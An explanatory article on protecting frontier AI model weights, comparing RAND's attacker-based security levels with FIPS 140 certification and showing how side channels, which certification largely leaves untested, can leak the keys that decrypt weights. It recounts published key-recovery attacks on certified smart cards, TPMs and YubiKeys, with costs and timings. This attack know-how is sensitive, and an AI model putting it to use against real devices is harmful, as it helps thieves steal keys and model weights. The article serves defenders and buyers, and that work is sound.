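# Security levels for AI model weights and the leakage that certification does not test

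## Model weights, encryption keys and what a security level says

A security level is a numbered grade for how well a product or an organisation protects something secret. The US standard FIPS 140 sorts encryption hardware and software into four levels, and since 1995 the United States and Canada have jointly run a programme that validates products against the standard. More recently, researchers have proposed levels for protecting the weights of the most capable AI models. Governments and customers mostly cannot inspect an AI company's data centre, so if they are to rely on a security level instead, they need to know what it means.

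### Why stolen weights stay stolen

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Running the model is largely arithmetic on an input with these numbers. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, lists only two things a thief would need besides the weights. One is computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other is the model's architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, which a thief might work out from the weights. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those models and prices are old now, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running a stolen one explains much of the interest in theft.

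The other part of the explanation is misuse. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. These safeguards are not part of the weights file. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said stolen weights could let people use its models without the protections it applies in deployment.

A developer cannot revoke stolen weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card or a company resets a stolen password. A copy works for as long as someone has a computer to run it, and the developer cannot know how many more copies exist. RAND counts at least one permanent leak, and arguably a second, of a model that was among the best at the time. It cites a Meta language model that leaked online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

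### Why protection comes down to keys

Encryption turns data into a form that only the holder of a key can read. A large model's weights fill a terabyte or more, while a typical strong key is 256 bits, or 32 bytes. A developer with good encryption can therefore worry less about every disk and cable that carries the weights and more about protecting the key.

A cryptographic module is the hardware, software or firmware, inside a stated boundary, that encrypts data and holds keys. Some modules are dedicated devices, called hardware security modules. A trusted execution environment does a similar job in an area of a processor that other software on the machine cannot read. RAND recommends relying more on such hardware as the attacker gets stronger, starting with a key management system and moving on to keys that a trusted execution environment generates and never releases. Against the strongest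 attackers, RAND recommends a new kind of device, modelled on the hardware security module, that would hold the weights themselves.

A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so they need some other protection while in use. Encryption also concentrates the risk in the key, because if a module leaks it, every copy that the key decrypts becomes readable.

### How a sealed device leaks

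A side channel is an unintended source of information about a secret. For example, the sound of typing can reveal a password, even if the screen shows only dots and the software that checks the password has no flaw, because the keys on a keyboard do not all sound alike. RAND cites a 2023 paper by Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad in which a phone's microphone picked up enough of the sound to identify passwords with high probability, at least in some circumstances, without anyone touching the computer.

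Chips leak information in similar ways. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes FIPS 140, lists running time, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions among the sources of leakage in its glossary entry *side channel*, and names cryptographic keys as a common target. The current that a chip draws varies slightly with the data it is handling. The electromagnetic field around the chip carries the same signal, according to IEEE's *Side-channel Attacks*, so an attacker who can place a probe close by may not need to reach the wiring.

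A device can therefore resist opening and still leak. Tamper resistance protects a device against being physically opened, probed or altered. For example, a hard casing may have a sensor that erases the key when somebody drills into it. FIPS 140-3 uses the term "non-invasive attack" for one that reads side channels without opening or altering the module. The sensor has no intrusion to detect in such an attack, because the module works normally while someone nearby takes measurements. Designers can defend against this by shielding the device, or by mixing random values into the computation so that the signal no longer tracks the secret. But these defences are engineered separately from the casing and sensor, so a product can have tamper resistance without side-channel protection, or the reverse.

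Leakage also makes a key easier to find. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, far too many for anyone to try. Side-channel measurements can give information about one small piece of the key at a time, such as a byte, which has only 256 possible values. An attacker who works on each of the 32 bytes separately has only 8,192 candidates to consider in total. The measurements take considerable work, but according to Tampere University's course text *Side-channel and fault attacks (advanced)*, the total effort is still orders of magnitude less than trying every key.

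Experts disagree about how much this matters in practice. When RAND asked them how feasible various routes to the weights were, side-channel attacks were among the routes they disagreed about most. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from PCs while outside the room, using equipment that cost $3,000. PCs are easier targets than hardened modules, so the result doesn't establish how vulnerable those modules are.

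### One bit per hour

Suppose a device leaks one bit per hour. Leaking a 256-bit key would take 256 hours, or under 11 days. Leaking a terabyte of weights, which is 8 trillion bits, would take about 900 million years. At any given leak rate, the weights take roughly 31 billion times as long as the key.

The calculation assumes that every leaked bit is correct and new. Real measurements are noisy, which slows the attacker down, but an attacker who has most of a key can guess the last few dozen bits. Neither correction changes a factor of 31 billion much. RAND likewise notes that many consider it infeasible to leak full weights through a side channel because of their size, but that a side channel can leak the key that decrypts them.

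Because the weights are large, one defence is to cap how much data can leave the servers holding them. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had put preliminary limits like this in place. The table shows what various rates would mean if an attacker could use all the outgoing capacity.

| Data leaving the system | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per hour | 10.7 days | about 900 million years |
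| 400 KB per hour | 0.3 seconds | about 285 years |
| 100 GB per day | under a thousandth of a second | 10 days |
| 1 TB per day | under a thousandth of a second | 1 day |

The 400 KB figure is RAND's example of a cap for researchers who need to run their own code on the weights. RAND advises planning for an effective model size of at most a tenth of the real one, since a thief could copy each weight at lower precision, or take only part of the model, and still have something dangerous. That would cut the 285 years to about 28, still a long time to go unnoticed.

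A service with millions of customers has to send out far more than 400 KB an hour. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates, very roughly, that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about a terabyte in size, so a cap set just above normal traffic would delay an attacker by only about a day. But to steal the model that quickly, the attacker would have to take over the whole outgoing stream, and customers would presumably notice. Ryan Greenblatt made this argument in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, and also proposed compressing a model's output so that the cap could be lower. Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply stop any theft short of getting past a data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance that they would be a useful line of defence. Some of RAND's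 experts thought output limits incredibly useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

A cap on outgoing data cannot protect a 32-byte encryption key, because any cap that lets a business operate will let 32 bytes through. Greenblatt adds that a careful design must also count side channels, such as the timing of messages, and expects that engineers can keep these negligible compared with ordinary traffic. That may well be enough to protect the weights, but a leak that is negligible compared with a terabyte can still be many times the size of a key.

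However, a stolen decryption key is useful only to someone who also has data encrypted with it. Encrypted weights are as large as unencrypted ones, so a cap slows their theft just as much. But encrypted copies tend to spread. RAND's lowest security level, meant to stop amateurs, lets weights cross an untrusted network such as the internet if they are encrypted, and other copies may remain on backups or discarded drives. An attacker could collect one of these copies long before getting the key. Other keys give access to a system instead of decrypting a file, and a thief with one of those still has to get the weights out past the cap.

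### Three things a level can mean

A threat model is a description of the attackers a system must withstand, including their access, skill, time and money. Some, but not all, claims about security need a threat model to make sense.

A hypothetical module in a rented data centre has a casing that erases the key when somebody opens it, and its maker advertises it as "Level 3". The label could mean that the module has particular features, the casing and the erasing circuit. It could mean that the module passed a test in which a laboratory opened the casing and confirmed that the key was gone. Or it could mean that an attacker with specified access and equipment would not get the key.

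If someone rents the neighbouring rack, sets up an antenna and reads the module's key after a month, the casing is still there and the laboratory's result is still correct. Whether a claim that the module withstands attackers has failed depends on which attackers it covered. The claim still holds if it covered only a cleaner with a screwdriver and ten minutes, but it was always false if it covered a patient neighbour with radio equipment. An inspector can check for features and a laboratory can run a fixed test without anyone deciding who the attacker is, but nobody can judge whether a module withstands attackers until someone decides that.

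Readers can easily mistake a list of security features for a claim about which attacks a product resists. Because the levels are numbered upwards, Level 3 sounds safer than Level 2 against every attack, including attacks unrelated to the features that separate the two. "Tamper-resistant" describes how a product is built, but readers can take it as a description of how well the product withstands attack. Official policy encourages the same mistake. Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), written with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, agencies treat unvalidated encryption as no protection, as if the data were plain text. That rule may be sensible for buyers who cannot judge encryption themselves, but it also encourages them to assume that a validated product protects the data against whatever threat worries them.

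The manual describes validation as "conformance testing to requirements", which means checking that a product meets a list of requirements, not trying to break it. Each requirement is a statement that must be true of the module. The vendor supplies evidence for it, and the laboratory carries out set steps. The levels are meant to suit different sensitivities of data and places of use, from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location. The location gives some idea of an attacker's access, but not of their skill, time or budget.

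Conformance testing uses a fixed list, so laboratories can apply the same steps to every product. Before the programme existed, each government office had to assess encryption products for itself, with no common requirements. Conformance testing also avoids relying on attempts to break a product, which depend on who makes them. A failed attempt may only mean that the team lacked skill or time. But conformance testing can find only the problems on its list, so a module can leak its key and still pass if the list for its level has no test for leakage.

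RAND defines each of its five security levels for model weights by the attackers it should stop, from amateurs up to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Anthropic describes its own security standards in a similar way, with one aimed at opportunistic thieves and a stricter one at sophisticated non-state attackers. These are claims about which attackers a system can withstand, which is what a worried outsider wants to know. But RAND provides no way to certify such claims, and it calls its lists of measures "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

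FIPS 140 has a testing programme but doesn't define its levels by attacker, while RAND defines its levels by attacker but has no testing programme. An AI developer can properly use both by putting FIPS-validated modules in a data centre that it designs to one of RAND's levels. A reader could easily suppose that the modules had been tested against the attackers RAND describes. For side channels, whether a numbered level suggests protection that nobody checked depends on whether anyone measured emissions from the device holding the keys, and on which attacker they had in mind when they judged the result.

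## Reading a FIPS 140 certificate

A working group from government and industry developed FIPS 140-1, which came out in 1994, according to the Federal Register (2019), the US government's journal of official notices. FIPS 140-2 followed in 2001 and the current version, FIPS 140-3, in 2019. When a product passes, NIST posts a certificate in a public database. The certificate and its accompanying policy document usually show whether the validation considered side channels at all, but the wording takes some interpretation, and the overall level does not provide this information.

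### One certificate, line by line

Certificate 5581 in the database of NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) covers the Go Cryptographic Module, a library that handles encryption for programs written in Go. It is one of more than 1,000 validations with the status "Active" and runs until 12 November 2031.

A reader should start with the boundary, because NIST validates a module and not the product or service around it. For a hardware module, the boundary includes the circuit boards, chips, power supplies, casing and firmware. *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Kim Schaffer, NIST, 2020) requires the vendor to supply a diagram of how the parts connect, with each line labelled by the type of information it carries. The Go module is software, so its boundary includes only the program files and the copy of them running in memory. The processor, the operating system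 and the application that calls the library are outside it. A company that advertises "FIPS-validated encryption" may have a certificate for only one small library.

A validation covers particular versions of a module, and a new version can wait a long time for its certificate. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) recounts that version 3.5 of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, shipped in April 2025 with new algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Its certificate came in November 2026, about 19 months later, and OpenSSL lists version 3.5.9 of the module under it. Security fixes can face the same delay, because a repaired module is a new version. Updating OpenSSL on a server also doesn't necessarily update the copy a product uses, since some manufacturers build their own copy into their products. The customer then has to wait for the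 manufacturer to release a new build. Anyone relying on a certificate should therefore ask which version is running.

The Go certificate also has a caveat, which begins "When operated in approved mode." Approved mode is the set of services that use NIST-approved algorithms, and many modules can also run outside it. *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it*, a 2026 blog post by 808bits, reports that a sales engineer at a large maker of hardware security modules said over 90 percent of customers who buy the FIPS-enabled devices turn FIPS mode off. One salesperson's figure is weak evidence about the market, but it's enough reason to ask an operator which mode a module is in. Under the rest of the caveat, NIST gives no assurance about the strength of keys that come from outside the module, so an application could load a weak key into a validated module without contradicting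 the certificate.

Next comes the overall level, which for the Go module is Level 1. Behind that number are separate ratings in eleven areas:

- module specification
- interfaces
- roles, services and authentication
- software and firmware security
- operational environment
- physical security
- non-invasive security
- management of keys and other sensitive values
- self-tests
- life-cycle assurance
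- mitigation of other attacks

The overall level is the lowest rating among the areas that apply. The certificate prints only those of the eleven ratings that differ from the overall level, on a line called "Security Level Exceptions." On the Go certificate, that line lists physical security and non-invasive security, both as N/A.

An area marked N/A does not count toward the overall level. Suppose a hardware module has Level 4 for physical security, Level 3 in eight other areas, and N/A for both non-invasive security and mitigation of other attacks. Its overall level is 3. If the vendor spends heavily on side-channel defences and gets a rating for them, the overall level is still 3 at best, so a buyer who compares products by overall level would see no improvement.

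For the Go module, N/A is partly reasonable. A library has no casing to drill into, and power consumption depends on a chip outside the boundary. N/A is less clearly justified for running time, which depends on the code as well as the chip.

The last thing to read is the security policy, a public document in which the vendor describes the module, its protections and how to run it in approved mode. NIST prescribes the contents and their order to make policies more consistent between vendors, as the testing laboratory atsec (2019) explains. That makes it easy to find the passages on non-invasive security and on mitigation of other attacks, where any side-channel defences should appear. The Go certificate does not list mitigation of other attacks among its exceptions, so the module has Level 1 in that area. That suggests the vendor claimed some defence, and readers can check the policy to see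 which attacks it covers.

### What the levels add

Each level includes the requirements of the one below it. The differences are clearest in physical security, but higher levels also have stricter rules on who may operate the module and how keys enter and leave it.

| Level | Added in physical security | Added elsewhere (examples) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts; no physical requirement for software | Approved algorithms and self-tests |
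| 2 | An opaque casing, with seals, coatings or locks that show if someone has tampered with it | Operators log in by role |
| 3 | A strong casing, and circuits that erase keys when someone opens a cover or door | Operators log in as individuals; keys that enter in pieces need at least two pieces |
| 4 | Sensors that detect penetration from any direction, and protection against deliberately caused faults | Operators need more than one form of identification |

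Software can reach Level 2 at most, so a Level 3 or 4 certificate means the module is at least partly hardware. Laboratory testing is also most demanding at these levels. Schaffer's *Derived Test Requirements* requires the tester to check the hardness of the casing at the lowest and highest temperatures at which the module will be used, stored or shipped. Extreme temperatures or voltages can make a chip misbehave in ways that expose secrets. At Level 3, the vendor can either build in sensors that shut the module down or erase its keys, or have the module tested across a range of temperatures and voltages. At Level 4, the sensors are compulsory.

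The tester also checks that keys can be erased, by giving the erase command, then trying to use each unprotected key that was in the module and confirming that it no longer works. Schaffer tells laboratories that they must describe their method and results for each test item, since a yes or no is not an adequate answer.

A module that passes these tests at Level 3 or 4 is much harder to open without losing the keys. But nothing in the physical security column limits what the module gives off while it works. A laboratory can measure the hardness of a Level 3 casing at two temperatures without ever measuring the module's electromagnetic emissions.

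### Where side channels went

FIPS 140-2 covered side channels under "mitigation of other attacks", a heading for attacks with no testable requirements, according to a table that atsec reproduces. Researchers had shown by 1999 that power measurements could reveal keys, so the problem was known when the standard was published in 2001, but there was no agreed way to test for it. The laboratory had something to examine only if the vendor claimed a countermeasure, which the vendor then had to describe in the security policy. Even then, the laboratory had no common pass mark. A vendor could get any level, including Level 4, without claiming a countermeasure.

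NIST first tried to change this in 2007. Its draft of FIPS 140-3 had five levels instead of four and included a section on non-invasive attacks under physical security. A revised draft in 2009 went back to four levels, but NIST adopted neither draft. When NIST issued FIPS 140-3 in 2019, it adopted ISO/IEC 19790, an international standard from 2012, instead of writing its own requirements, and used a companion standard for the tests. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* describes the result as having "few major technical requirement changes", but one change is that non-invasive security became a separate area, as noted in atsec's (2024) comparison of FIPS 140-2 and 140-3.

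The new area is an advance on paper, but it applies only to defences that a module has. At Levels 1 and 2, a vendor has to document its defences against the listed attacks and give evidence that they work. At Levels 3 and 4, a laboratory has to test the defences against approved metrics, which are set measurements with a pass mark. A vendor that has built no defences can treat the area as not applicable, so approved metrics alone might not oblige anyone to add protection.

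The metrics themselves are the bigger problem. ISO/IEC 19790 leaves them to Annex F, which a national authority may replace entirely with its own list. NIST did so in March 2020 with SP 800-140F, Schaffer's *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (2020), which approved no metrics. The *Derived Test Requirements*, published the same month, could also have changed the tests, but its entries for non-invasive security and mitigation of other attacks both read "No change".

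The new standard has a non-invasive section, but laboratories had no requirements to test against, so NIST had to tell them how to handle it. In May 2021 it added item 12.A to its Implementation Guidance, a set of rulings on how to apply the standard. Under this item, side-channel defences count as mitigation of other attacks, the heading they had in 2001, until SP 800-140F has requirements.

NIST still appears to have no approved metrics for testing leakage, more than seven years after FIPS 140-3 was approved. Schaffer (2021) published a draft revision of SP 800-140F that August, and the comment period closed a month later. In a note added in January 2025, NIST says it "continues to develop this publication". NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, last updated in November 2025, lists the 2020 document as the published version and the revision as a draft. The change log for the guidance, NIST's *FIPS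 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, runs to September 2025 and shows no later amendment to 12.A. ISO/IEC 17825, which ISO/IEC (2024) reissued in a new edition, contains an international set of metrics, but NIST has not adopted it for this purpose.

A new edition of the underlying standard may eventually reopen the question of leakage testing. ISO/IEC 19790:2025, "Security requirements for cryptographic modules", came out in February 2025 in ISO/IEC's series *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025). ISO/IEC's matching test standard has separate clauses on non-invasive security for Levels 1 and 2, for Level 3 and for Level 4. But under NIST's list, laboratories still test against the 2012 edition. At a 2025 conference in Toronto, Carolyn French went through parts of the new edition that will need guidance from the validation programme, according to atsec's *Highlights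 from ICMC 2025* (2025). Adopting the new edition would not necessarily bring in leakage tests, because NIST could again substitute its own list of metrics.

For now, a laboratory testing a Level 3 module has to check the casing, the erasing circuits and the response to heat, cold and voltage. It has to look at side channels only if the vendor claims a defence against them, and then it checks that the vendor has documented which attacks the defence is for. At Level 4 the vendor must also document how the defence works and how to test its effectiveness. But the vendor chooses the test method, so two Level 4 modules may have gone through quite different side-channel tests, or none if their vendors claimed no defence.

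If the exceptions line on a hardware certificate lists both non-invasive security and mitigation of other attacks as N/A, the validation gives no evidence about leakage, whatever the overall level. The module may still be well protected, since a vendor can build in defences without claiming them or have them tested under another scheme. A rating under mitigation of other attacks means the vendor has claimed some defence, but the claim might cover only timing, for example, and not radio emissions, so the reader has to check the security policy.

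### The end of FIPS 140-2

A reader may also come across FIPS 140-2, the older standard, since manufacturers could get certificates under it for new modules until 2022. NIST had long planned to move all FIPS 140-2 certificates to its historical list in September 2026 (its page gives both the 21st and the 22nd as the date). *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026), an article published on the 21st, reports that the move took place that day.

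A certificate can be marked "historical" without anyone having found a flaw in the module. NIST had said that agencies could use active FIPS 140-2 modules in new systems until that date, and it still supports buying and using them for existing systems. But "FIPS 140-2 Level 3" is no longer a current validation, so a supplier who advertises it for a new system should have to explain why. The move to FIPS 140-3 is no reason to worry less about leakage, because a module that moves from a FIPS 140-2 to a FIPS 140-3 certificate at the same level may have gone through new self-tests and paperwork without having its emissions measured in either validation.

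### The charge of a false sense of security

Critics of FIPS 140 say that certificates make people feel safer than they should. 808bits argues that a validation proves much less than most buyers suppose. The post cites validated products that turned out to have serious flaws, some of them leaks. Zorz (2026), in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, similarly argues that security certification in general shows which version and configuration of a product somebody evaluated, not whether the product is secure today.

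For side channels, the charge is that buyers assume a high level covers attacks that nobody tested for, and that they then do less to protect themselves, for instance by putting a module in a shared building because it is Level 3. The structure of the levels makes the first mistake easy. The second claim is plausible but harder to show, because we can't tell from a flaw in a validated product what its buyers believed or would have done without the certificate.

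NIST promises only conformance to listed requirements. That is a fair defence of a laboratory that did its job, but a less convincing defence of the programme, because NIST also says that one of the programme's goals is to give federal agencies a "security metric" for buying equipment. People use metrics to compare products, so NIST can't reasonably blame careless readers alone for expecting more than conformance.

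Defenders can also point out that the gap is public. The exceptions are on the certificate and the policy is free to download, so nothing is concealed, and a professional buyer has little excuse for skipping a check that takes a few minutes. But the wording is confusing. On the Go certificate, "N/A" next to physical security means that software has no casing. On a hardware module's certificate, "N/A" next to non-invasive security means that the programme assessed nothing there, even though every working chip has emissions. A newcomer would naturally take it to mean that the risk doesn't arise. The underlying requirement is also hard to look up, because ISO sells its standards under individual licences and NIST has only a limited number of copies to give out. Replacing "N/A" with "Not tested" in such cases would remove most of the confusion and take up barely more room on the certificate.

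Many modules sit where no attacker can measure them. Reading a chip's electromagnetic field generally takes a probe close by, and a module in a locked cage inside a guarded building may never have a hostile one near it. For many owners this is a good reason not to pay for leakage protection, and a rule that forced every Level 3 vendor to provide it would waste some money. But this argument depends on the site, which the certificate does not describe. The same Level 3 model can go into a vault or into a rack next to a stranger's. Distance also doesn't block every side channel, because an attacker can sometimes measure timing over a network or from another program on the same machine. An AI company could make this argument for the module that holds the key to its model weights, but it would have to show who can get near the module, including its own staff and contractors, and what else runs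 on the machine. If it worries about foreign intelligence services, a locked cage alone is a weak reason to go without leakage protection.

The best argument for FIPS 140 is that a common minimum standard is valuable even if it leaves things out. 808bits criticises the programme but credits it with having "killed off a generation of snake-oil crypto" and calls the rule against buying unvalidated products sensible. Wrongly implemented algorithms and keys that survive deletion are dangerous wherever a module is located, and an attacker can exploit them without an antenna. The programme also has a long-standing backlog, and OpenSSL waited 19 months. If leakage tests made the wait longer, some buyers would use older software in the meantime.

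This seems right for Level 1, and it's a good reason to keep the programme. The argument is much weaker for Levels 3 and 4. Level 1 already requires correct algorithms, and buyers pay more for the higher levels because they expect somebody to get hold of the device, or at least get close to it. A person prepared to cut through a hardened casing could quite possibly bring a probe as well.

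## Checking the record of certified products

A product whose certificate gives no evidence about leakage may still be well protected, or someone may already have published a way to read its keys. Finding out requires more than reading the certificate, because certificates and known vulnerabilities are in separate databases that often use different names for the same product. It also helps to know why a certified product failed. Some products leaked because nobody had to test them for leakage, some leaked even though a laboratory was supposed to test for it, and some had faults that no leakage test would find.

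### Matching a certificate to a known flaw

The Athena IDProtect smart card is a good one to practise on. Its entry in NIST's database of validated modules, *IDProtect with LASER PKI*, lists FIPS 140-2 Level 3 and the exact firmware, "Athena IDProtect 010B.0352.0005". The entry is now on the historical list because of "sunsetting", which is routine expiry, and it contains no warning about a flaw.

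A search for the firmware number leads to Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2019-15809*, a record of a publicly known vulnerability. According to the record, an attacker who can time hundreds to thousands of the card's signatures can compute its private key. The record lists firmware 010b.0352.0005 as affected, so anyone who still has this card should assume that it leaks.

Searching for "Athena" would miss other cards that probably have the same flaw. *Minerva*, the page where the Centre for Research on Cryptography and Security (CRoCS) at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic published the flaw, lists four more FIPS 140-2 certificates as likely affected. They cover cards sold by Valid, SafeNet and TecSec. The researchers tested only the Athena card and inferred the rest from a shared component, the code for the ECDSA signature algorithm, which NIST had validated under number 214. A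 buyer can do the same, because a module's entry lists a validation number for each approved algorithm. Two products with the same number may well share code, so a flaw in one is a reason to ask about the other.

A certificate can also cover a different version of a product with the same name. A trusted platform module, or TPM, is a component that keeps keys for the rest of a computer. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on the ST33TPHF2ESPI, a TPM chip made by STMicroelectronics, and gives its certification as FIPS 140-2 Level 2. But NIST's *Certificate #3680* covers a chip of that name at overall Level 1, with Level 3 for physical security. NIST's *Certificate #2795* covers one at Level 1 that follows an older TPM specification than the chip the researchers tested. There may be another certificate at Level 2, or the paper may give the wrong level. A buyer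 who knows only the chip's name can't tell which certificate applies without getting the hardware and firmware versions from the supplier.

The lack of a CVE number doesn't prove that a product is secure either. In *Lessons learned from blackbox analyses of software and hardware cryptographic implementations* (2025), Petr Švenda, a member of the Minerva team, describes a flaw in Intel's TPM firmware that exposed a private key after only nine signatures. He explains that the flaw never got a CVE number because the product was "outdated". A careful search therefore has to cover research papers and use the names of the chip and software library inside the product as well as the product's own name.

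### Leaks that nobody had to look for

The Minerva researchers recovered the Athena card's private signing key in about 30 minutes, with an ordinary card reader and a laptop. They needed the card and the ability to make it sign, but they didn't open it or hold a probe near it. Someone with the key can sign as the card's owner, who has no reason to suspect anything because the card isn't missing.

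The card leaked because it used the wrong version of its signing functions. The software toolbox for its chip included "secure" and "fast" versions, and according to its documentation, the fast ones had no protection against power analysis and must not be used for secure data. NXP, which had bought Athena, later confirmed that the card used the fast version. The toolbox's certificate dates from 2009 and one of the card's own certificates from 2012. When the researchers found the leak in March 2019, the fault had been in the card for about seven years and in the toolbox for about ten.

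FIPS 140-2 didn't require the laboratory to test for leakage, but the vendor had still written about it. *IDProtect with LASER PKI*, sec-certs' automatic index of the card's documents, picks out two kinds of power analysis in the security policy. CRoCS says that the affected cards' documents claimed resistance to side-channel attacks. A reader who sensibly checked the policy for side-channel defences would therefore have found some claimed, even though the card leaked its key.

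The card also had a Common Criteria certificate. Common Criteria is an international scheme in which a laboratory evaluates a product against a document stating what the product protects. The document for this card excluded the ECDSA functions from the security requirements. The card therefore had two certificates, neither of which gave any assurance about leakage from its signatures.

Jančár, Sedláček and colleagues report in *Minerva*, their research paper on the flaw, that new NXP products don't use the vulnerable code. Existing cards stay vulnerable, they report, because updates to such cards are often almost impossible to deploy.

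TPM-FAIL, published the same year, described a similar leak in a more common type of product. A TPM is supposed to keep its keys secret even from someone who controls the computer's operating system. With that control and no laboratory equipment, Moghimi and colleagues recovered a private signing key from the STMicroelectronics chip in about 80 minutes by timing some 40,000 signatures. Jančár and colleagues then reanalysed the same measurements and needed only 900 signatures, which the chip would produce in under two minutes. An attacker limited to 10,000 measurements would therefore have failed in 2019 but succeeded against the same chip a year later.

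Moghimi and colleagues also attacked Intel's firmware TPM, which runs on a small processor built into Intel chipsets. The attack took four minutes with administrator rights, 18 minutes as an ordinary user and about five hours over a local network against a server that used the TPM to prove its identity. Because this last attack ran over the network, a locked cage would not have protected the server. The researchers showed the network attack on Intel's product, not on the certified STMicroelectronics chip.

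The FIPS rules explain how the STMicroelectronics chip could get its FIPS certificate, but not how it also got a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+. The Common Criteria requirements for TPMs explicitly included protection against timing attacks, so the evaluators were supposed to check for timing leaks. The company had a corrected chip within four months of hearing from the researchers, so the leak wasn't especially hard to fix once found.

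### Leaks that evaluators missed

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) is stronger evidence that evaluation can fail, because laboratories had so many chances to find the leak. Infineon, one of the biggest makers of security chips, supplies a software library that handles signatures on them. Chips with this library went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations between 2010 and 2024, at the highest or second-highest grade for resistance to attack. *EUCLEAK* found that the library leaked throughout that period.

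Roche works at NinjaLab, a French company that tests security chips, and demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device that people use to log in to websites. The attack recovers the private key for one account, which lets the attacker make a copy of the device that works for that account. The attacker has to open the plastic case and then take electromagnetic measurements for a few minutes, using equipment that costs about €10,000. Roche used a more expensive oscilloscope on the YubiKey, worth another €30,000, but is confident that the cheaper one would have worked. Computing the key took about 24 hours and could take less than an hour with more engineering. The research was spread over two years, with long pauses.

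Tamper resistance may have helped a little. An earlier teardown of the YubiKey range, which Roche calls "not so careful", destroyed the FIPS version. The ordinary YubiKey 5C took a few minutes to open and still worked afterwards, though an attacker would have to repackage it before returning it.

Infineon had built in a defence that mixed a random number into the sensitive calculation. The number was only 32 bits long, and the company fixed this by making it as long as the secret it protects. An evaluator who checked only whether the library had a side-channel countermeasure would have found one.

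Two other teams had come close to finding the flaw. In 2019 the Minerva researchers timed signatures on a card with an Infineon SLE78, the chip family in the YubiKey 5. They listed the card as "deemed secure" but warned that their tests might not be exhaustive. The same year, Moghimi and colleagues noticed that the signing time of an Infineon TPM varied, but found no way to exploit this. Roche counts that TPM series among the affected products. The variation was at least a hint of the flaw, though it may have had another cause.

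Švenda attributes the many evaluations that missed the leak mostly to a lack of time. A laboratory has specialist equipment and inside knowledge of the design, but creative attacks rarely fit into a four-week evaluation, while academics or a state can spend years on one. Laboratories also want to keep vendors as customers. Recertifying a changed product is expensive, so vendors tend to leave protection as it is until somebody breaks it. Švenda's group specializes in finding flaws, so he might be expected to want laboratories to do more of that work, but the difference between Roche's two years and a laboratory's four weeks is still large.

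Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, moved to its own library in May 2024, but owners can't update the firmware on older keys. A conference talk by Roche (2025), also titled *EUCLEAK*, includes a useful list for buyers of the affected and fixed versions of Infineon's library for each chip family. According to that list, Infineon had fixed versions for newer chips by March 2025, but apparently none for the SLE78 family.

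NinjaLab advises people to keep using affected security keys, because the keys are mainly meant to stop phishing and the attack takes physical access, expensive equipment and skill. This is good advice for somebody logging in to their email, but it's much less reassuring for a module that holds the key to a frontier model's weights, if the likely thief is an intelligence service that can easily afford €10,000 of equipment.

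### Faults that were not leaks

An RSA key, another common type, depends on two large prime numbers that nobody should be able to guess. In 2017 researchers reported that Infineon chips generated primes that followed a pattern. The flaw, known as ROCA, affected one to two billion chips by Švenda's figures, including 25–30% of the world's TPMs. Finding the private key for a 2048-bit public key should take over six million billion processor-years. With ROCA it took 140 processor-years, or about seven weeks on 1,000 rented processors.

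The attacker needs only the public key, which owners share freely, and never has to go near the device. Even a perfectly shielded chip could have produced keys that a stranger could break. Infineon's TPMs were also certified, and Moghimi and colleagues count ROCA as an earlier case in which Common Criteria failed to provide the security it was supposed to.

A different kind of test, comparing the statistics of generated keys, would have had a good chance of finding ROCA. Švenda's group did this with more than 60 million fresh RSA key pairs from 22 software libraries and 16 smart cards, and Infineon's keys stood out. A certification programme could run such a test without an antenna, though the testers would need to know roughly what patterns to look for.

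The encrypted USB sticks of 2010, which Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim sold with FIPS 140-2 Level 2 certificates, had a cruder fault. The encryption was sound, but a program on the user's PC checked the password and then sent the stick an unlocking message that was the same for every stick of that type, whatever the password. *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked* (Schneier on Security, 2010) recounts how the German security firm SySS wrote a small tool that gave an attacker with a stolen stick and a PC immediate access to all the data.

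A buyer can guard against a fault like this by examining how the whole product decides to release its secrets. The buyer can start by checking whether the boundary described on the certificate includes the part that verifies the password. If it doesn't, the validation may provide little evidence about whether a thief can get in.

### What the whole record can and cannot show

We can't tell from individual failures how common failure is. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) made the most ambitious attempt to study the whole record in *sec-certs*. They built a free tool that takes weekly snapshots of Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certificates and extracts security details from the documents, and they assessed the entire collection of Common Criteria certificates. An algorithm matches products to entries in the National Vulnerability Database, the US catalogue of known flaws, without needing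 examples labelled by people. The tool also maps references between certificates, so someone who hears about a flaw in a chip can look for the certified cards and devices built on it. Roche used the project's website and records from Germany's certification body to count the evaluations in which EUCLEAK had gone undetected.

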